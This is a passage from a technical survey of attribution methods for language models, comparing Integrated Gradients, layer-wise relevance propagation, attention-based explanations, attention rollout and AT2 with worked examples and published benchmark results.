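$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so both formulas give the input a score of 0, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The output has saturated, which means that a small change in the input doesn't affect it but a large one can.

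Gradient scores can also be misleadingly small when a language model is confident. The gradient of a token's log-probability is a sum of differences between the gradient of its logit and the gradient of each other token's logit, weighted by the other token's probability. If the token has a probability of 0.999, these weights add up to only 0.001, so every score is likely to be tiny, even if deleting one sentence would make the token improbable. The ranking of the scores may still be right, but their size is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on the prompt.

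*Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?* proposes adding second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope changes. Its example is the function $\log(1 + e^z)$, which is almost flat when $z$ is very negative. At $z = -10$ the slope is about 0.00005, yet raising $z$ to 2 would raise the output to 2.1. The second derivative at $z = -10$ is also about 0.00005, so adding it doesn't solve the problem. In the function of Sundararajan and colleagues, the second derivative is exactly zero at $x = 2$. The method also masks each token and measures how the model's predictions change, which can detect the effect but, like leave-one-out, requires a run for every token.

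### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects slopes at many points between a baseline $x'$ and the real input $x$. We move along the straight line

$$x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x')$$

as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(x(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

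Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change, $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives one term for each input, and that term is the input's score:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores therefore add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For a language model, $i$ indexes the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is usually the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding.

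In the saturated example, the input goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. With five steps, it measures the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and computes a score of 0.8. With 25 steps the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding steps if the two differ too much.

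### How unique is Integrated Gradients?

Every curved path from the baseline to the input also gives a complete set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two input features that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniqueness results like this one cover only a class of methods chosen in advance, so they don't show that Integrated Gradients is the only reasonable choice.

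Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both inputs have a baseline of 0. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, the first input is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives the other 0. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0 to their actual values. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. I think it makes sense that the two methods score the second input differently, because lowering it slightly from 3 has no effect on the output, but setting it to 0 reduces the output to 0.

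### Baselines, and points that match no word

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors and a zero vector is the shortest possible. Unlike a black image, which is a valid input to an image classifier, a row of zero vectors doesn't correspond to any text. Real tokens, such as padding or end-of-sequence tokens, can be used instead, but they can affect the output themselves. The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. If a target's logit is 12 for the real prompt and 9 for the baseline, the scores add up to 3 and leave the other 9 unexplained. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because nobody can tune the baseline when the correct attributions are unknown.

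Like the baseline, the points along the path are unlike anything the model saw in training. Halfway along, for example, every embedding is half its normal size. Liu and colleagues examined this problem in Llama 3.2 1B. In their example, the model could describe someone as "liberal", and the plain gradient norm highlights the word "Columbia" earlier in the text. Integrated Gradients gave much more weight to the first few tokens, which obscured "Columbia".

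Liu and colleagues traced this to the start of the path. When the embeddings were at about 1% of their normal size, the gradients were large and almost entirely at the earliest positions. They explain this by the attention sink, a tendency of attention heads to put a lot of weight on the first tokens, whatever they are. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. Because Integrated Gradients averages gradients over the whole path, the large ones near the baseline dominated the result.

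Datta, Wang and colleagues report more favourable evidence in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They used integrated gradients to score the worked examples in a prompt, and found that the scores reliably captured how much each example influenced the prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients. The prompt's format also affected how faithful the scores were. An example contains many more tokens than a word does, so errors in the scores of single tokens may partly cancel out.

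### When the model switches experts along the path

The derivation of completeness assumes that the output changes smoothly. Mixture-of-experts models violate this assumption. In these models, a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks called experts, and a tiny change in the embeddings can change which experts the router selects, making the output jump.

Suppose an output equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1, and $x + 5$ once $x$ reaches 1, because the model switches to a different expert. Increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 7. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 2 and leaves out the other 5, however many steps we use.

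Nguyen measured the missing part in OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 of the questions from the experiment on the model's own words. He calculated the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts again at every step, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen then froze the routing, so that each token used the experts selected for the real prompt throughout the path. The median gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Freezing reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200.

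Two smaller mixture-of-experts experiments showed broadly the same pattern. Nguyen also ran the code on a linear model, where it recovered the exact scores, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the gap.

Freezing the routing also changes what the attribution measures. A word may matter because it causes the router to select a certain expert, and freezing removes that effect. The scores miss this influence even when the routing is recomputed, but freezing also removes it from the total, which is part of why the scores then add up to the total more closely.

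The inaccurate scores still ranked tokens fairly well. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, with fresh routing, the target's logit fell more than with random orders for 91% of the targets. In the reverse test, which restored tokens in order of their scores, the method beat random orders for 78%. The gap correlated only weakly with success on either test (−0.26 and −0.22). Random orders are a low standard, but the results show that the ranking can still be useful when the gap is large. A large gap does make it wrong to treat the scores as shares, for example by reporting that a sentence accounts for 30% of the logit.

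### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues propose going back to a single gradient and choosing more carefully what to differentiate. Their three scores all start from $y$, the model's final hidden vector. Multiplying $y$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token, gives the logits.

Semantic Scope differentiates the logit of one chosen token, so it is the gradient norm under another name.

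Temperature Scope differentiates the length of $y$, which controls the model's confidence. If $y$ doubles in length but keeps its direction, every logit doubles. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the first token's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. This score suits tasks such as continuing a series of numbers. In one example, the model spread its probability over about 20 numbers, and the correct one was 84. A map for the logit of "84" would leave out what made the neighbouring numbers likely.

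Fisher Scope concerns the whole distribution over next tokens. The obvious approach would be to differentiate the distance between the old distribution and the new one. But that distance is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its slope at the starting point is always zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, given by the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big)\, W$$

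Here $p$ lists the probabilities of all the tokens. The matrix measures how much the distribution changes when $y$ moves in each direction. Fisher Scope picks the direction that changes the distribution most and measures how far each prompt token can move $y$ along it.

If only two tokens have any real probability, the formula simplifies to

$$F = p_1 p_2\, (w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their rows in $W$. The strongest direction is then $w_1 - w_2$, and the score is proportional to the gradient norm of the difference between the two logits. In this case Fisher Scope is a contrastive attribution that finds its own foil, which may be part of the reason it does well without being told the target.

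The main test used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a dataset in which the last word is hard to predict without the full passage. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the average fall in the correct word's log-probability:

| Model | Random | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
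| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |

Every method is far better than chance. The new scores are only slightly better than the plain gradient norm, except on the Qwen models. Integrated Gradients is never the best method here and does especially badly on two of the models, despite taking about 20 times as much computation.

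Integrated Gradients did beat Fisher Scope in one comparison, on German-to-English translation with Gemma 3 4B, where it caused a fall of 1.34 and Fisher Scope caused one of 1.20. But when Liu and colleagues filled the gaps with padding tokens instead of zero vectors, the falls were 0.42 for Integrated Gradients and 0.46 for Fisher Scope. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zeros, so filling the gaps with zeros may have favoured it.

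### Dividing the output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, doesn't ask what a change in the input would do. It starts with the target's logit and divides it among the neurons of the last layer. Each neuron then divides its share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, and this continues down to the embeddings. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

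$$\sum_t R_t^{\text{input}} = \dots = \sum_t R_t^{\text{last layer}} = \text{logit}$$

In an ordinary linear layer, neuron $j$ adds up contributions $z_{ij}$ from the neurons below it, and each of those gets relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

If a neuron sums contributions of 6, 5 and −1 to get 10, and its relevance is 20, it passes back 12, 10 and −2 to its inputs. The small number $\varepsilon$, which has the same sign as the sum, prevents division by almost zero when contributions cancel. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the rule by assuming that relevance is conserved and that each input's share is proportional to its first-order effect, measured from zero.

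In a network made only of linear layers, these scores would equal the leave-one-out scores for replacing each input with zero. Real networks also contain steps that need their own rules. An activation function, which transforms one number at a time, passes its relevance back unchanged. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size, and the usual rule treats that divisor as a constant. Biases, the constants that layers add, absorb some relevance, so in practice the scores don't add up exactly to the logit.

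### Two ways through attention

The hardest step is attention, where the network multiplies attention weights by value vectors and both depend on the prompt. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights, then traces the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys that produced them.

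For example, suppose a head attends to three positions with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their values are the scalars 3, 1 and −1. The head's output is 2.01 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 2.16. If its relevance is also 2.16, CP-LRP assigns the three values relevances of 2.01, 0.24 and −0.09. AttnLRP assigns each value half as much, for a total of 1.08, and assigns the other 1.08 to the attention weights.

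AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is

$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the match between query and key, and $a_i$ is the resulting weight. With matches of 2, 1 and 0, the relevances come to 0.56, −0.14 and 0. These add up to 0.42, so more than half of the 1.08 has disappeared. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that this step doesn't conserve relevance and compare the loss to what biases absorb.

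The argument for AttnLRP is that attention weights carry information too. Suppose a prompt lists platform 4 for Anna and platform 7 for Ben, then asks for Anna's platform. The model copies "4", but the name in the question determines which number it copies. A method that holds the attention weights constant could easily miss the name. The argument for CP-LRP, which does hold them constant, is that using a bad rule to propagate relevance through the weights may give worse attributions than not propagating it through them at all.

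ALTI-Logit is a related method that works forwards. A transformer's final vector is the sum of the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, so the logit is also a sum with one term per block. ALTI-Logit divides the attention terms among the prompt tokens, using estimates of how much each token has contributed to each position by that layer. Like CP-LRP, it treats attention weights as constants. It doesn't divide the feed-forward terms, so the token scores add up to only part of the logit.

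### The same product with different relevance

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that when relevance is split equally between two factors, the attributions depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first. Going backwards, the last multiplication gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which splits into 6 and 6. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

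| Method | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out with zeros | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so no difference in their behaviour could justify swapping the scores of 2 and 4. The swap violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the property that such networks get identical attributions. Methods that use only outputs or ordinary gradients have this property automatically.

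The softmax rule has a similar weakness. If we add 5 to all three matches in the attention example, the attention weights don't change, but AttnLRP's relevances for the matches change from 0.56, −0.14 and 0 to 1.97, −0.84 and −0.71.

To test the effect of grouping, You and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that had identical weights but grouped the multiplications in attention differently. This was possible because the classifiers used a simplified form of attention without a softmax. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the multiplications, so we can't regroup it in the same way, and the experiment doesn't measure how large the error is in a real language model.

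### Two studies that disagree

Arras and colleagues tested these methods on their sentences about singular and plural verbs, counting only the cases that the model got right. They scored each method by the mean reciprocal rank of the verb's subject, which is 1 if the subject always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The method they call LRP is CP-LRP.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
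|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chance | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP is clearly the best method on the Llama models, but ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, and the plain gradient norm is slightly better than the others on BERT. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking of methods depends so much on the model, though they noticed that ALTI-Logit assigned a lot of relevance to the start-of-text marker on Llama.

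The answer key also affects the score. Arras and colleagues found 0.81 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, while an earlier study reported about 0.60. The earlier study's key always used the first subject in the sentence, even when that subject belonged to a different verb.

You et al. instead used leave-one-out scores as the standard, measuring how masking each token changed the logit. They computed the correlation between these scores and each method's scores for BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which contains single sentences from reviews, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews.

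| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Here CP-LRP does much better than AttnLRP on short texts and about equally well on long ones. To find where AttnLRP goes wrong, You and colleagues switched to CP-LRP's treatment of attention in only some layers. On SST, switching the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve did. They suggest that attention in several of these layers is spread evenly over many tokens. The softmax's gradient is then small, although removing a token could still have a large effect.

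The disagreement more likely comes from the task and the standard used for evaluation than from the models, because Arras and colleagues also tested BERT, and AttnLRP beat CP-LRP there. Subject-verb agreement depends on picking out one noun from several. Attention weights are suited to this, so a method that traces relevance through them should have an advantage. The sentiment of a review, by contrast, can come from many words at once. The measures differ too. Reciprocal rank depends only on where the subject appears in the ranking, whereas a correlation depends on the scores of all the tokens, including dozens of unimportant ones.

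Neither standard shows exactly what the model used. An answer key records what ought to matter, and leave-one-out undervalues words that repeat each other's information, which are common in film reviews. When You et al. removed tokens from SST one at a time, starting with the highest scores, AttnLRP's order reduced the model's output faster than the orders from CP-LRP and leave-one-out. On IMDB, CP-LRP's order reduced it faster than AttnLRP's. Computing leave-one-out scores for the agreement sentences would show whether the task or the standard is responsible.

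The near-zero correlation for Integrated Gradients also calls for caution, because some of it could come from how You et al. rescaled the scores. They divided each set of scores by its total so that the set added up to one, which reverses every sign when the total is negative. For Integrated Gradients, the total is negative whenever the baseline has a higher logit than the real text.

### Time and memory

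| Method | Passes through the network for one target |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input, Jacobian Scopes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| CP-LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward |
| Integrated Gradients with $m$ steps | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
| Leave-one-out with $d$ sources | $d + 1$ forward |

For one short prompt, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. At those speeds, a gradient map would take about 0.1 seconds, and Integrated Gradients would take about 2 seconds with 20 steps or 29 seconds with 300. Leave-one-out with 50 sentences would take about 3.5 seconds. Integrated Gradients can therefore take longer than the ablations it is meant to replace, unless the sources are single tokens.

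A backward pass also needs more memory than a forward pass, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results from every layer. Lee and Millan Arias compared methods on an image classifier, using a 12-gigabyte graphics card. Gradient times input ran about ten times as fast as AttnLRP but used 2.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.96 for AttnLRP. Integrated Gradients ran out of memory. Processing its steps one at a time avoids this, but loses the time saved by running them in parallel.

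Most of the extra work in using LRP is in the software. The standard AttnLRP code needs a modified copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias instead wrote rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, which covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 different models. In a simpler approach, Arras and colleagues rewrote a few steps of the network so that the outputs stay the same but ordinary gradient times input gives the LRP scores. For example, to split relevance equally between two factors, they compute half the product normally and add the other half as a constant, which halves the gradient. These changes made AttnLRP about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B and nearly twice as fast on BERT.

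For a long prompt, a sensible compromise is to compute one gradient or AttnLRP map, then delete each of the ten highest-scoring passages in turn. This takes one backward pass and about a dozen forward passes. The deletions will show which of the ten scored too high, but not which passages the map scored too low, so it helps to delete a few low-scoring ones as well.

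## Why attention weights are not attributions, and how they can help

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so mapping them needs no ablations or backward pass. Each weight measures how much one head in one layer reads from one position, which isn't the same as the effect of that position's token on the output. The weights look like shares of credit because they are never negative and a head's weights at one position add up to one. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so 512 different weights connect the last token of a prompt to any earlier one. Anyone making an attention map has to pick one of these or combine them.

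### From a weight to an effect

Attention weights multiply value vectors, which differ in size. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The first token adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, and the second adds one of length 0.5.

Values can also push the output up or down, but weights have no sign. Imagine a tiny model in which one head's output is the logit of the answer "4". The prompt contains a start-of-text marker and two platform numbers:

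| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| "4" | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| "7" | 0.1 | −8 | −0.8 | −0.91 |

The logit is 0.2. An attention map would rank the start marker highest, although the marker adds nothing to the logit. The map would also show "7" as weak support for the answer, although masking "7" raises the logit to 1.11. Masking the start marker also raises the logit, to 0.67, because the weights of the other two tokens grow so that they add up to one.

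The start marker in this example is an attention sink, like the first tokens that distorted Integrated Gradients in Llama 3.2 1B. A head's weights must add up to one even when the earlier text contains nothing useful to it, so the leftover attention goes to the sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, observed this effect while measuring how attention falls with distance in small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, average attention to the token 80 places back was about 90% lower than to the token 5 places back. At a distance of exactly 100, it jumped to 3.7 times the level at distance 5, because the tokens they sampled there were at the start of the text.

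Another problem is that after the first layer, a token's vector can contain information from other tokens. If a prompt contains "Anna's train leaves from platform 4.", the vector at the full stop may include the platform number. A head in a later layer could get the number from there, and the attention map would highlight the full stop. Feed-forward networks and further layers then transform the head's output. You et al. cite an earlier finding that transformers can work surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that don't depend on the text, which suggests that much of the model's predictive power lies outside the learned attention weights.

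Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how much the missing sign matters. They compared nine explanation methods on text classifiers and models that answer questions about images. For each method, they removed the part of the input with the largest score and recorded whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. Methods whose scores are always positive, including raw attention, did worst. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient greatly reduced these mismatches, because the gradient indicates whether more attention would raise or lower the output.

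### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, three papers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions. They mostly studied text classifiers built on a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector for each. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and the model classifies the weighted average. Each word has only one weight, so there is no need to choose among heads and layers.

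Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention ranked words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out scores did. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset:

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
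|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on roughly two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed much better with each other than either did with attention. The last column shows a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Attention agrees well with gradients in that model, so the weak agreement in the recurrent models probably comes from their mixing information between words.

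Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights of trained models and left everything else unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found another set that highlighted words such as "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They argue that a map of the original weights is misleading in such cases, because the model would have made the same prediction if it had attended to other words. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words determine how those notes are classified, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction a lot.

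Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard by asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the final classification step, even if those vectors no longer represent single words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others and ran that step again. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases.

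They then removed items one by one until the decision changed, ordering them by either attention weight or the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals more often than the attention order did, by a ratio of at least 1.6 to 1. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results.

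*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with replaced weights. A film review in the dataset has 179 tokens on average, and the classifier reduces them to a single number. Many sets of 179 weights will produce the same number, so it isn't surprising that searching separately for each review finds one. The trained model would never have produced those weights, because it computes attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. The paper also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

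Their tests gave mixed results. When they forced the attention to be uniform, the F1 score (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey-or-baseball task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped the two news tasks because replacing the weights can't reveal much when the model does almost as well with uniform ones.

For a fairer version of the experiment, they trained new models to imitate the original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model performed as well as the original with considerably different attention. Alternative weights therefore exist for a whole dataset, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found for single reviews.

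Wiegreffe and Pinter next gave different sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the model scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This information is weaker than an attribution, because a word can be useful for the task in general without causing a particular prediction.

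For attribution, the correlations that both sides accepted matter more than the argument over replaced weights. An attribution should predict how the output changes when we remove a word, and attention predicted this only weakly.

### What carries over to language models

The numbers from 2019 don't transfer to today's models. Serrano and Smith note that they didn't test models with several heads or with self-attention, both of which transformers have. The finding that we can often shuffle the weights without consequence probably doesn't transfer either, because attention is a transformer's only way to move information between positions. Bastings and Filippova (2020) give supporting evidence in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Translation models get much worse with uniform attention, whereas text classifiers barely change.

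The mixing problem does carry over to transformers, and it is probably worse there. The recurrent models had a single attention layer on top of one network that mixed information from different words, but a transformer mixes it again in every layer.

Bastings and Filippova argue that the debate overlooked a simpler option. Gradients, relevance propagation and ablation were designed to show developers which input words mattered for a prediction. These methods follow the computation from the input to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way. Researchers even judged attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly. Using attention instead also saves little effort, since a gradient map needs only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova still consider attention worth studying for other purposes, such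 as finding out what particular heads do.

The argument against raw attention holds up well, but it doesn't show that gradients are better in every model. Average attention nearly matched ContextCite on Llama-3-8B, though not on Phi-3-mini, which suggests that the weights contain useful information.

### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout tries to account for mixing by combining the attention of all layers. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $A^{(l)}$, whose rows show how much each position reads from the others, and multiplies the matrices:

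$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\, \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Attention rollout starts from the identity matrix, in which each position contains only its own token. Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens. In the second layer, the last position gives a weight of 0.6 to position 2, 0.4 to itself and 0 to position 1. In the first layer, position 2 gives 0.9 to position 1 and 0.1 to itself, and position 3 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the three positions in order. The first token's rollout score for the last position is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the other two tokens score 0.18 and 0.20. The first token would score zero if we used only the second layer's weights.

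Each layer also keeps a position's old vector and adds the attention output to it. The usual implementation accounts for this by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix. This assumes the old vector and the attention output are equally important, which may be far from true.

Rollout can also make attention sinks look more important than they are. In a model that reads from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose every other position gives half its attention to the first token in every layer. After averaging with the identity matrix, each layer moves a quarter of the remaining weight to the first token. After 16 layers, the first token has 99% of the rollout score, even if its value vectors are all zero.

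You and colleagues point out that rollout ignores value vectors and feed-forward networks. A method by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) addresses the value vectors by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = a_{ij}\, \lVert v(x_j) \rVert$$

In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are 0.09 and 0.5, so the ranking is correct. An attention sink with a short value vector also gets a low score. But a length is never negative, so the method still can't distinguish support from opposition, which is why it was among the worst in the test by Liu and colleagues. In the platform example, it would score the start marker 0, "4" 1.0 and "7" 0.8, as if both numbers supported the answer. A value vector can also be long but point in a direction that doesn't affect the target. And because the formula covers only one layer, it doesn't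 solve the problem of mixing.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention weights but treated heads differently from one another. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report on an American football game and has to find Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. While the model writes that he made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, head 4 in layer 19 attends to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words, and averaging over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

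Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of source $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the head gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the target. Suppose a model has two heads. One gives weights of 0.6 to sentence A and 0.2 to sentence B, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.35 for both sentences. If ablations show that the first head is informative and the other isn't, AT2 might learn coefficients of 2 and 0, which give scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

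Training works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and the model's answer.
2. For each example, mask a random half of the tokens on average and record the log-odds of the answer. Do this 32 times.
3. For each ablation, add up the AT2 scores of the tokens that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the measured log-odds.

AT2 must be trained once per model, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite with 32 ablations per answer would use the same number to explain 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only if you explain more than that.

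Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of summaries and questions. By both top-k drop and LDS, it did better than gradients and average attention, and about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each answer with many ablations. This was true even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also worked well for sentences, though the researchers trained it only on single tokens.

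AT2 also outperformed gradients and average attention on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The sources in this test included parts of that reasoning as well as any documents in the prompt.

Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. That includes the time to recompute the attention weights, which efficient implementations of attention often don't store. Using AT2's scores to shorten HotpotQA contexts improved the answers more than using scores from a surrogate model with 32 ablations.

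The formula has limits that training can't remove. A head's coefficient can be negative, but it is the same for every prompt, so AT2 can't adjust when the value the head reads supports the answer in one prompt and opposes it in another. AT2 also ignores the size of the value vectors. The coefficients reflect which heads were informative in typical examples, so AT2 could produce a misleading map for an answer that depends on an unusual mechanism.

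### Changing attention and watching the output

AT2 uses interventions only during training. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead presents a method, Attention Bias Optimization, that changes the attention for the answer being explained. The method grew out of an experiment with contradictory statements. A long prompt gave the same password first as "Yin", later as "Vin" and finally as "Kin". When asked for the password, the model preferred "Yin". The researchers then added a positive number, called a bias, to the attention scores of the tokens in the second statement before the softmax. As they increased the bias, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed to "Vin".

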